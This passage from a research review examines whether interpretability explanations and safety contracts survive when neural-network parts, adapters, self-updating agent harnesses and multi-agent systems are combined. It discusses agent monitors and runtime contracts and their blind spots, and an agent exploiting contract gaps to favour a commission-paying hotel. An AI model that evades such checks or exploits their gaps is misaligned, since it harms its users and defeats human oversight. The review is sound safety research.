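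Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They would prefer a public platform where researchers keep adding replications and criticisms, and a system that tracks which assumptions each claim depends on. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about one network. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

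Such disclosure would help readers judge whether a circuit is real, but it may not tell an integrator where the circuit applies. As an example, Lin and Liu rewrite the best-known circuit for indirect object identification and list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route to the answer, replacing signals doesn't activate other routes, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. They don't list the sentence patterns or names. A paper could meet all five requirements and still leave out the condition that failed most often in the tests by Rai and colleagues. A sixth requirement, to state the range of prompts and report results outside it, would fix this.

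### Guarantees about the discovery data

Changing a few examples can change which circuit a discovery procedure finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running an existing procedure on many random subsets of the examples. The method keeps a part if nearly every run selects it, excludes a part if nearly every run rejects it, and leaves the rest undecided and out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples would not change these decisions.

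If each run deletes each example with probability p and a decision needs agreement in more than a share τ of runs, r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. The standard setting for images is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. The paper reports values of r up to 59 with larger sets of examples, but at the same τ, r = 59 would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

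An integrator who has the original examples can check this condition by counting the changes. But moving to a new context tends to replace most or all of the examples, which is far more change than the guarantee covers. The certificate also covers only which parts the procedure selects, so it doesn't show that the circuit explains the model's answer to any particular input.

The researchers also report that certified circuits do better on unfamiliar images, but this evidence is hard to interpret. On one difficult set of images, the full model classified 7% correctly, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. A circuit that is right on 94% of the images also can't be an accurate account of a model that is right on 7% of them.

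Anani and colleagues contrast their approach with one by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, which proves that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. That condition is closer to what an integrator needs, but it has the same narrow range as the formal explanations above, and the method works only on small networks.

### Proofs built from explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for the whole model. The researchers trained 151 very small language models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies the number that received the most.

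There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. A proof that uses part of the explanation needs about 4 million times less computation and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Using more of the explanation reduces the computation by another factor of about 16, but lowers the guarantee to 70%.

The guarantee weakens because the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The unexplained parts have little effect in practice, but nobody knows how their errors combine, and the worst-case error grows quickly from one part of a network to the next. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

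The theorem includes an exact condition, that every combination of four numbers is equally likely. An integrator can compare this condition with the new operational profile and calculate a new guarantee. If no combination is more than five times as likely as before, the error rate can't exceed 5 × 4.7% = 23.5%, so accuracy is at least 76.5%. Gross and colleagues say that their method also extends to other distributions, which would give a tighter figure. Model size prevents wider use. For a language model that people use in practice, nobody can write down the distribution of prompts in this way, and the unexplained parts are much larger.

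### What it costs to certify a mechanism

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate how many experiments are needed to establish a claim about a mechanism. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer in at least 90% of cases. To test it, they run the model on one prompt, replace the output of those heads with what those heads output on a paired prompt, and check whether the model now prefers the other prompt's answer. Unlike average faithfulness, this gives the share of prompts on which the replacement works.

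The cost depends mainly on how far the true share is above the threshold. With a 5% chance of certifying a false claim, the minimum average number of trials is ln(20)/D. For a single set of heads that succeeds with probability μ, and a threshold τ, D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)). For a threshold of 90%:

- If the heads carry the answer in 95% of cases, D ≈ 0.0167, and the minimum is about 180 trials.
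- If they carry it in 91% of cases, D ≈ 0.00057, and the minimum is about 5,200 trials.

The usual practice of estimating the share from a fixed batch of prompts can be very unreliable near the threshold. With 100 prompts, it accepted false claims 38% of the time when the true share missed the threshold by half a percentage point.

He and colleagues then tested 223 such claims on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. They had predicted how many trials each claim would need, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. Finding the candidate heads took far more work, about 8 million trials that each needed less computation.

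Showing that no smaller set of heads would be enough is much harder. Ruling out each head on its own in a model took about 1,000 trials, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. An integrator who only wants to know whether certain heads are enough doesn't need to show this. Someone who wants to disable a mechanism needs to know whether other parts could do the same job, and even a certificate that no smaller set is enough doesn't rule out another sufficient set of the same size.

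These certificates apply to one trained model and one population of prompts. The researchers compared ten training runs of the same language model that differed only in random seed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate at indirect object identification. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three, and the smallest set they found in the last run had five. During one run, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. An integrator who receives a retrained model therefore can't keep the old certificate just because accuracy is the same.

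The condition on prompts is easier to deal with if the integrator has access to the model's internals. The integrator can then draw new prompts from the intended use and rerun the test on the same heads, without repeating the whole search. He and colleagues also certified, for each of five models, that removing one direction from the model's internal signals stops it from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. This took only 120 to 200 trials per model. The requests came from an existing collection, and a reply counted as a refusal if one of a list of phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens (words or parts of words). An integrator whose users write in another language would need new requests and a new list of phrases before relying on the result.

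## Whether explanations still hold when learned parts are joined

He and colleagues certified mechanisms inside the models where they had found them. An integrator who joins learned parts also needs to know whether explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole, and whether an explanation of one part stays true when someone moves that part or changes the model around it. Explanations have no formula like the one for combining contracts, although researchers have recently proposed some rules.

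### Do explanations of parts add up?

Suppose a model estimates the risk of heart disease, and an analyst has correctly explained how it handles age and how it handles blood pressure. For one patient, age alone doubles the risk and blood pressure alone triples it. Together they raise the risk to six times the baseline if the model multiplies the two effects, or four times if it adds the extra risks. The two explanations don't show which way the model combines them.

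Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) use a similar example in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* to argue that "composition itself requires explanation". Their criterion requires a claim about what each piece of a model does, a claim about how the pieces combine at each place they meet, and evidence for every claim.

They apply this to regression models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. With five inputs, "these five factors add up" explains the whole model well. With 10,000 inputs, each weight is just as easy to explain and the factors still add up, but saying so gives a reader almost no insight. The larger model would pass only if someone could group its inputs meaningfully, for example into demographics and laboratory results. This judgment is about human understanding, and a computer can predict the large model's output as exactly as the small one's, so an integrator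 who only needs predictions may not mind if the model fails.

Merry and colleagues demonstrate the criterion on PREDICT, a heart-risk model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. They explain its 12 predictors one by one, then four groups of predictors, then the whole model. This shows that a real model can meet the criterion, though PREDICT's formula was already simple and public. Meeting the criterion is sufficient for a model to be explainable, but not necessary. The demonstration also concerns only what the model computes, so the explanation would stay true in a country where PREDICT's risk estimates were wrong.

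For neural networks, they argue that even a small dense network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, too many to search for meaningful pieces. But the usual methods for finding circuits rank connections instead of trying every subset, so the number alone doesn't prove that the search is impractical.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mathematical framework, in which the meaning of the whole model follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are wired together. A model can be explained by labelling the parts in its wiring diagram or by describing what those parts compute, and the framework requires both to give the same explanation. Each label must also contain enough detail to rebuild the part's function to within a chosen tolerance, which rules out labels like "a mathematical function".

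If every part can be rebuilt exactly, so can the whole. If the parts are rebuilt only to within a tolerance, errors can build up. For example, in a chain of ten parts that each double any error they receive and add 0.001 of their own, the final error is about 1.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest explanation of a model is no longer, in bits, than a description of its wiring, its parts and the method for interpreting them. Simplifying the model therefore shortens this description only if it saves more bits in the wiring and parts than it adds to the interpretation method. In their example, a toy classifier of animals and colours, the part that identifies colour also receives a signal it doesn't need. Cutting that connection reduces the wiring and parts from 1,824 bits to 1,744. The theorem limits only the length of an explanation, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation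 will predict what a part does in a new combination.

### Joining circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (October 2026) joined far more circuits than earlier studies had. They pruned HuBERT, a speech model, 39 times to get one circuit for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether its sound is present in a syllable.

Merging two circuits by keeping every connection that either one uses worked badly. Circuits that kept 15% to 20% of the weights overwhelmed those that kept only 2% to 3%, and a connection that one circuit needed could harm another. The researchers therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix at a time. They accepted each merge only if no circuit's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, fell by more than 0.02.

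The merged system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately. At least some circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices, and all of them shared 30.3%. No single circuit could transcribe a syllable, but the unmerged circuits could do so together. This new ability came from how the researchers arranged the circuits. An extra circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and a fixed template orders the two sounds. The system handles only syllables with one consonant and one vowel.

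The order of merging mattered, unlike the order in which an integrator composes contracts. Adding vowels one at a time gave 77.9% accuracy on vowels, while merging them in pairs, then fours and so on gave 81.8%. By the researchers' formula, the second method takes about 11,000 evaluations for 15 vowels. The researchers used tests to find which matrices the circuits could share, and didn't need an explanation of how any circuit works.

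*Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) studies what makes two circuits compatible, using tasks such as counting forwards or backwards through weekdays, months or musical notes in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model represents each of these cycles as positions on a circle, but the circuits for different tasks share few neurons (median overlap 0.12).

While the model worked on one task, such as months, the researchers switched off the neurons of another task's circuit, such as weekdays. They then gave those neurons the values they have on a weekday prompt. This restored more of the model's lost preference for the right month when the weekday prompt asked for the same step, such as two places forward, than when it asked for a different one. The difference was 65% of the loss (95% confidence interval 47% to 84%). Knowing that both circuits use a circle is therefore not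 enough to predict whether one can help the other, because the operation has to match as well. A finer measure of similarity between operations barely predicted which pairs worked best.

Only three of the seven circuits met the researchers' standard on new prompts, and a second model provided too few comparisons to confirm the result. The rest of the model also kept running during the tests. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) warn in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that such tests don't prove the selected parts could do the job alone, which an integrator would need to know before extracting them.

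### Merged models and adapters

People who build on language models combine parts more often by merging adapters. An adapter is a small set of weights that someone trains for a purpose, such as medical questions, and adds to an existing model. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four adapters, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine, to Llama 3.1 8B:

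| | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four adapters at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four adapters at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

Some of the loss occurs even without combining the adapters. When the researchers tested adapters one at a time, three of the six adapter-test pairs scored worse than the original model. Using the adapters at half strength protects the original model's abilities, but these two tests don't show whether the adapters' own skills survive.

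An adapter's most basic context assumption is that it will be used with the weights it was trained on. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 public adapters and found that only 7.5% both matched their declared base model exactly and changed it by more than a trivial amount. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. Including it and another adapter that did almost nothing raised the loss in mathematics performance from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points.

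Other assumptions are harder to spot. Makers of image adapters often train each one to respond to the same made-up word, "sks", followed by the kind of subject. This is harmless when each adapter is used alone, but *MORE* (2026) reports that the shared word becomes a source of crosstalk between subjects when the adapters are combined.

Adapters can also differ in ways that have no effect when each works alone. An adapter stores its change to the model as a product of two matrices, BA, and doubling B while halving A leaves the product the same. But *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that connecting the matrices of several adapters can give a result that depends on the arbitrary choice of B and A. This is the kind of incidental detail that Parnas didn't want other programmers to rely on.

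Better methods of combining adapters can reduce the damage. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how far each adapter may alter the main directions in the original weights. This cut the average loss caused by merging from 20.2 points to 5.4. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) chooses and weights adapters separately for each input, and found no sign that destructive interference dominated.

*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) gives weaker evidence about merging. It reports that merging a medical adapter with one trained to follow instructions made forbidden reasoning text 3 to 15 times as common. But the paper's formula for this figure compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of merging them.

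Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found that the damage in failed merges came from the separate changes themselves, not from interactions between the added parts. Zhu measured interaction as the difference between a merged model's internal signals and what the separate changes would add up to. For example, if a signal is 10 in the original model, 12 with the first change, 13 with the second and 17 with both, the interaction is 17 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 2. Where merging had ruined performance, removing this interaction repaired none of the damage.

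This suggests that two changes can add up exactly as expected and still push the model into a state where the rest of it no longer works. Similarly, the horizontal bias on Ariane 5 was a valid result but too large for the next operation. Zhu worked mainly with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but smaller repetitions on two other models gave consistent results. According to *Model Merging* (2026), interference still has no established formal definition in the field. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) treats success as depending on both the pair of models and the merging method, and questions an earlier proposal that some models are simply easy to merge.

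### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a new task, changes the model that an explanation describes. Researchers often explain a model's internal signals with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each signal down into a few features from a large dictionary. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small language model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately, then used the dictionary Google had made for the original model to describe the signals before and after fine-tuning.

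The raw signals kept a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. But the similarity of their dictionary descriptions fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer, and features unrelated to the new tasks changed too. Someone who compared only the raw signals could wrongly conclude that the old explanation still applied. However, the low score may be because the model now uses different features or because the old dictionary fits its signals less well.

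Other studies found less disruption. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a larger model on mathematics and found that this mainly affected a small subset of features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) deleted half the weights of Gemma 3 1B. The share of variation in the signals that the old dictionary failed to reproduce rose from 1.1% to either 2.4% or 7.7%, depending on how the weights were chosen. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalized any change that added or removed features during training, and the old dictionary then missed at most a quarter of the variation. It is encouraging for an integrator when a dictionary still reproduces the signals, but whether the descriptions of its features still fit has to be checked separately.

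Fine-tuning can also change a model's circuits. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compared ways of predicting the circuits of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and found that methods based on the original model's mechanisms did not predict the changes. A method designed to estimate the effects of training came closer.

### When other parts compensate

An explanation of one part can fail because other parts respond when that part changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation occurred in several models but was incomplete.

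*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, where three attention heads do much to produce the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

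Studying the intact model may not reveal a backup. While the main part works, a backup that produces a signal only when that part is silent looks the same as a part that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two. Their method therefore measures how much each part matters before and after removing the main heads, and ranks parts by the increase. It identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so a list of backups applies only to the removal tested.

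In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a compensating part already works against the main part in the normal model, rather than switching on as a backup when the main signal is removed. Its contribution to the answer is a + γλ, where a and γ are fixed numbers and λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when removed and −1 when reversed. If a is 1 and γ is −3, the part normally contributes −2, which counts against the answer. Removing the main signal changes this to +1, so the part seems to have switched on even though it still follows the same rule.

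Ahmad and colleagues tested this rule on true-or-false judgements in four language models. Of 81 internal directions that the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. The rule held only for signal strengths that occur naturally. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed it. Gong and colleagues' proof still matters for any backup that is dormant. But if most compensation follows Ahmad and colleagues' rule, an integrator could predict much of it from small changes, without removing anything.

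### When one direction serves several purposes

Overlap between features causes a different problem. A model's internal signal is a list of numbers, and researchers usually treat each feature as a direction in the space those numbers define. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

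If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.1, adding 1 unit of the first changes the reading of the second by 0.1, which may be too little to notice. A newly joined part that adds 10 units of the first changes that reading by 1. An explanation of the second feature could therefore be correct in the old model and fail in the new one, even though the parts that use the feature haven't changed.

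*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) formally defines this interference and studies how reducing it keeps the effects of a change separate. But keeping the parts' weights at right angles may not be enough. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) kept adapters' changes strictly at right angles and found that this alone did not keep their meanings separate.

### What an explanation would have to say about neighbouring parts

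For a joined system to be predictable, an explanation of a part would have to specify at least:

- the exact version of the model around it
- which signals it reads, and the range of values for which the explanation holds
- which other parts read its output, including through overlapping directions
- which parts respond when it changes, and by how much
- how its output combines with theirs.

Ahmad and colleagues come closest on the responses of other parts, because they give a number for each response and a range in which it holds. They also estimated from the weights alone which parts would respond most strongly. The rank correlation between these estimates and the measured strengths was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model, but the estimates don't show whether a part will help or oppose.

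Gong and colleagues identify the parts that respond to a particular removal. When they added the heads that their method ranked highest to the name circuit, a measure of what the circuit left out fell from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models, completing circuits this way worked better than adding random parts.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes it easier to check for dependence within a circuit by training the model further until the circuit is small. A circuit with 1,000 connections has 499,500 pairs of connections to test, while one with 50 has 1,225. The resulting explanation describes the retrained model, so an integrator would have to use that model instead of the original.

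In all three studies, the neighbouring parts had been trained together in one model. A part from another model has not been trained with its new neighbours, so researchers would have to measure how the neighbours respond to it after joining them, or estimate this from the weights beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues tested their estimate only between parts of the same model.

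## Assembling AI agents and tools under contracts

An AI agent combines a language model with instructions, a memory and tools, such as a search function or a payment service. These parts connect through text and tool calls, which people can read and record, so an integrator can inspect the connections more easily than those between parts inside a neural network. But the parts also change more often. A firm might replace the model twice a year, add a tool every week and let the memory grow with every conversation. If it checks each new part only on its own, it will soon be running combinations that nobody has tested.

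### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that two agents can sometimes do something forbidden together that neither can do alone. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "whoever has all of these can also obtain that". Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives the closure, which is everything the system can reach. A system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

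The smallest case has three capabilities and one rule. Suppose u₁ is reading customer records, u₂ is sending messages outside the firm, and f is disclosing customer records to outsiders, which the firm forbids. The rule is that any system with both u₁ and u₂ also has f.

- Agent 1 has only u₁. The rule doesn't apply, so its closure is {u₁} and it is safe.
- Agent 2 has only u₂. Its closure is {u₂}, so it is safe too.
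- Together they have {u₁, u₂}. The rule now adds f, so the pair is unsafe.

This can't happen if every rule needs only one capability, because one of the agents could then already reach f alone.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew the effect. To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two benchmarks and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Most of these steps are probably harmless, such as booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules, so the figure doesn't measure danger. Replications on two more benchmarks were still pending, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

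An integrator who knows the rules can quickly check a particular group of agents by computing the closure of their combined capabilities. Spera instead proposes listing in advance all the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any one capability is removed. Spera claims that even recognising such a set is computationally hard (coNP-complete). This seems wrong, since it takes only one closure calculation for the set and one for each way of removing a member. Listing all the sets can be slow, because there may be exponentially many. In practice, the main difficulty is probably knowing the rules, because a closure calculation can't find a dangerous combination that nobody wrote down.

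### Whether better components can help

Spera concludes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". The proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that joining two agents puts all their capabilities into one pool. Designers can prevent that by limiting what each agent passes on. Suppose the two agents have these contracts:

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | nobody gives it a way to send messages outside | it discloses no records to outsiders and passes none to other agents |
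| Agent 2 | nobody gives it customer records | it discloses no records to outsiders and sends no messages for other agents |

Each agent's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. The argument is circular, but it is sound by Abadi and Lamport's induction because both guarantees are safety properties. The pair is therefore safe, even though the rule is still true and the firm still has both capabilities.

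These contracts assume that every other agent also keeps customer records from Agent 2. If the firm adds a third agent that can read the records and has no such contract, it may pass them to Agent 2. Agent 2's assumption would then be false, even though Agents 1 and 2 had kept their guarantees. The integrator therefore has to recheck the assumptions whenever an agent, shared file or memory joins the system. The contracts also prevent some useful work, since the pair can no longer email customers copies of their own records.

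Spera is right that testing each agent's own abilities isn't enough, because adding Agent 2 changes Agent 1's context, much as the motorway changed the distance sensor's.

### Updates that are safe only separately

Similar failures can occur inside a single agent. An agent's harness is the software around its model, including its memory, prompts, stored procedures and tools. Some agents now update their own harnesses from experience. In an example from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account to those the group can access. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

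A September 2026 study ran each request with four versions of an agent: one with neither of two updates, one with each update alone, and one with both. A case qualified only if the first three versions were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. A qualifying case counted as a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates, and the researchers inspected its actions for evidence that the combination was responsible. The updates came from existing methods for improving agents and were not designed to cause harm. All versions used the model Qwen3-32B.

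| Benchmark | Cases run | Cases that qualified | Failures with both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking only) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The researchers also tested updates three at a time, which takes eight versions of the agent. In 15 of 138 qualifying cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent failed only with all three updates, so testing every pair would have missed these failures.

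Zhang and colleagues don't offer these rates as estimates for deployed agents. All 600 AgentDojo cases are variants of one refund calculation, run with ten pairs of updates that share one new tool, so a few bad combinations could account for all 22 failures. The study does show that such failures can arise without an attacker, among the kinds of parts that firms routinely update.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. An agent with ten memories, ten instructions and ten tools has 300 pairs and 1,000 triples in which each item is of a different type, and one new memory adds another 120 combinations. A monitor therefore works from a list of combinations that have already occurred or that a smaller language model has flagged as plausible. When all the parts of a listed combination become active for the same action, the monitor checks that action before it takes effect.

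| Method | Failures remaining, out of 43 | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 | 81–140 s |
| Retest the whole harness after updates | 12 | 77–138 s |
| Retest only the behaviour an update may affect | 14 | 17–34 s |
| Monitor the listed combinations | 3 | 20–33 s |

The monitor called the safety check for only 20% to 34% of actions, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as when the check ran on every action. But the safety check used each benchmark's own criteria for a violation. In a real deployment, someone first has to specify what the agent must not do.

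### Contracts on tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses requirements on an agent's tool calls as contracts. The assumption covers what the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, permissions and other agents' actions. The guarantee covers the agent's own calls, including their order and number. In one example, the guarantee is that an approval occurs, that no refund comes before it and that no refund exceeds $42. If the agent obtains approval and then proposes a $50 refund, the paper's program, ContrAgent, blocks the call before it runs.

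That contract assumes nothing about the agent's surroundings. Suppose it also assumed that a policy service always supplies valid authorisation data. ContrAgent would then distinguish three situations:

| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The data are valid and the agent proposes $40 after approval | nothing has failed so far |
| The data are valid and the agent proposes $50 | the agent has broken its guarantee |
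| The service supplies invalid data | the assumption has failed |

ContrAgent intervenes in the last two cases but reports a different cause for each, so the operator knows whether to investigate the agent or the service. If the contract requires a confirmation after every refund, a missing confirmation breaks the guarantee only when the session ends, because the agent could still send it until then.

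The final verdict on a recorded session can hide an agent's fault. If the agent breaks its guarantee by paying out $50 and the service then supplies invalid data, the final verdict shows only that the assumption failed. Abadi and Lamport had warned of this weakness. The live monitor avoids the problem by stopping at the first violation, and someone replaying a recording can avoid it by reading the verdict after each step.

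Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on 280 customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and hotels, using the model gemini-2.5-flash. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
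| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt but stayed at 98% with contracts. The share of permitted tasks completed with contracts fell to 68%, because contracts can stop bad actions without making the model more capable.

The contracts were less thorough on recordings from other models, where they caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Perfect detection of the most important event would have raised that rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover. A language model helped write the contracts and people reviewed them, but neither step guarantees completeness.

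ContrAgent can find conflicting contracts in its library. Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work, so the program doesn't yet check whether one agent's guarantee satisfies another's assumption.

### Proofs attached to actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to submit, with every tool call, a mathematical proof that the call keeps the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

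In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a procedure that both sides have chosen. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 payment. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The hotel is then rated 5, and the agent books another, rated 8, for €900. The Airlock pays the €300 only after the visa arrives and the bookings are complete, and it does so without asking the family again.

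Suppose the agent has committed €1,700 and wants to make a payment of at most €250, including fees. The payment tool comes with a model of every state that a payment could lead to, including failed and half-finished payments. For every situation consistent with what the agent can see, the agent has to prove that the model covers this call and that all the resulting states satisfy the contract. The model has to cover the call because an empty set of states would satisfy any contract. The total can't exceed €1,950, so the proof is possible. A further payment of up to €100 could bring the total to €2,050, so no valid proof exists for it.

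The researchers prove that the protection the parties specified holds for as long as the contract is active, whatever the agent tries to do. The deployment has to supply seven conditions:

1. The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
2. The model of each tool covers everything the tool can do, including outside changes while it runs.
3. The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls.
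4. The Airlock runs as specified and uses each proof only for the call it concerns.
5. The records remain true descriptions of the world.
6. If the records are true and satisfy the clauses, the parties have the protection they specified.
7. The agent can act only through the Airlock.

None of these conditions depends on the agent's motives or abilities, so an integrator can replace the agent without justifying them again. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording whether the parties have proved each condition, named a party who answers for it, reduced the risk through tests and monitoring, or accepted the risk. For example, the payment provider could answer for respecting spending limits and the Airlock's operator for isolating the agent.

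Developers can package tools with their models and proofs as modules, then reuse the proofs in other contracts. To combine a payment module with a booking module, they have to show that running either one doesn't change the other in ways the other's proofs exclude. A merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module's proofs must allow for charges while that module is idle. Jones's rely-conditions similarly specify which outside changes a component must tolerate.

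Protection of the whole system still has to be proved separately. If a contract uses two payment providers and limits each to €2,000, the agent could spend €4,000. To enforce a total budget of €2,000, the contract has to limit the combined spending.

The researchers have checked their proofs in Lean, but they haven't yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need, how long the search takes or what it costs. A call can't run without a proof, so a slow search could leave useful work undone. The framework covers only one agent under one contract so far.

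### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) compose contracts across agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In their example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as they would on a chessboard. They have to press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

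Each contract covers one or more steps, such as pressing the blue plate at a certain point in the plan. For each step, it sets a time limit and a minimum chance of success, and it specifies how the team chooses the next step. The step must meet that minimum even from the worst position in which it could begin. If two components satisfy contracts for different steps, and the same agents can carry out both sets of steps, the components together satisfy the combined contract. If each step in a six-step plan succeeds at least 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds at least 0.99⁶ ≈ 94% of the time. To reach 95%, each step needs a success rate of about 99.15%.

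This rule is simple because of another assumption, that agents not assigned to the current step stay idle and don't interfere. The team therefore works on one step at a time, and in some tests it needed more moves than teams trained by other methods.

The contracts don't specify which agent must carry out each step, so the training program can reassign steps. After about 0.94 million training moves, the king succeeded at its first plate only 1% of the time and at reaching the throne 55% of the time. The program switched to another route and gave some steps to the knight and the rook. By 2.75 million moves, all six steps on the new route had estimated success rates of at least 98%.

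On three small benchmark games, with five training runs each, the teams completed every final test. The other methods were less consistent and, in a limited timing comparison, took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. But the success rates are estimates from test runs, not proven minimums for the worst starting position, so the rate calculated for the whole team isn't proven. An integrator who moved a trained agent to a new maze would have to test it from any new positions where its steps could begin.

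### What the record leaves out

ContrAgent and the Airlock check an agent's actions but not its reasons. If the hotel that paid a commission had been rated 7, the travel contract would have allowed the agent to book it, even if a better hotel had cost less. The family would have seen only a permitted booking. A record of such bookings is therefore weak evidence about what the agent would choose under a contract with different gaps.

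Some harm doesn't appear in the pattern of tool calls. ContrAgent identified 87% of the unsafe sessions in a set of 571 recorded sessions. Xiao and colleagues explain that recognising the rest depended on understanding what the agent and user meant, which a check on tool calls can't do.

A contract can also omit something its parties took for granted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange an unusable trip.

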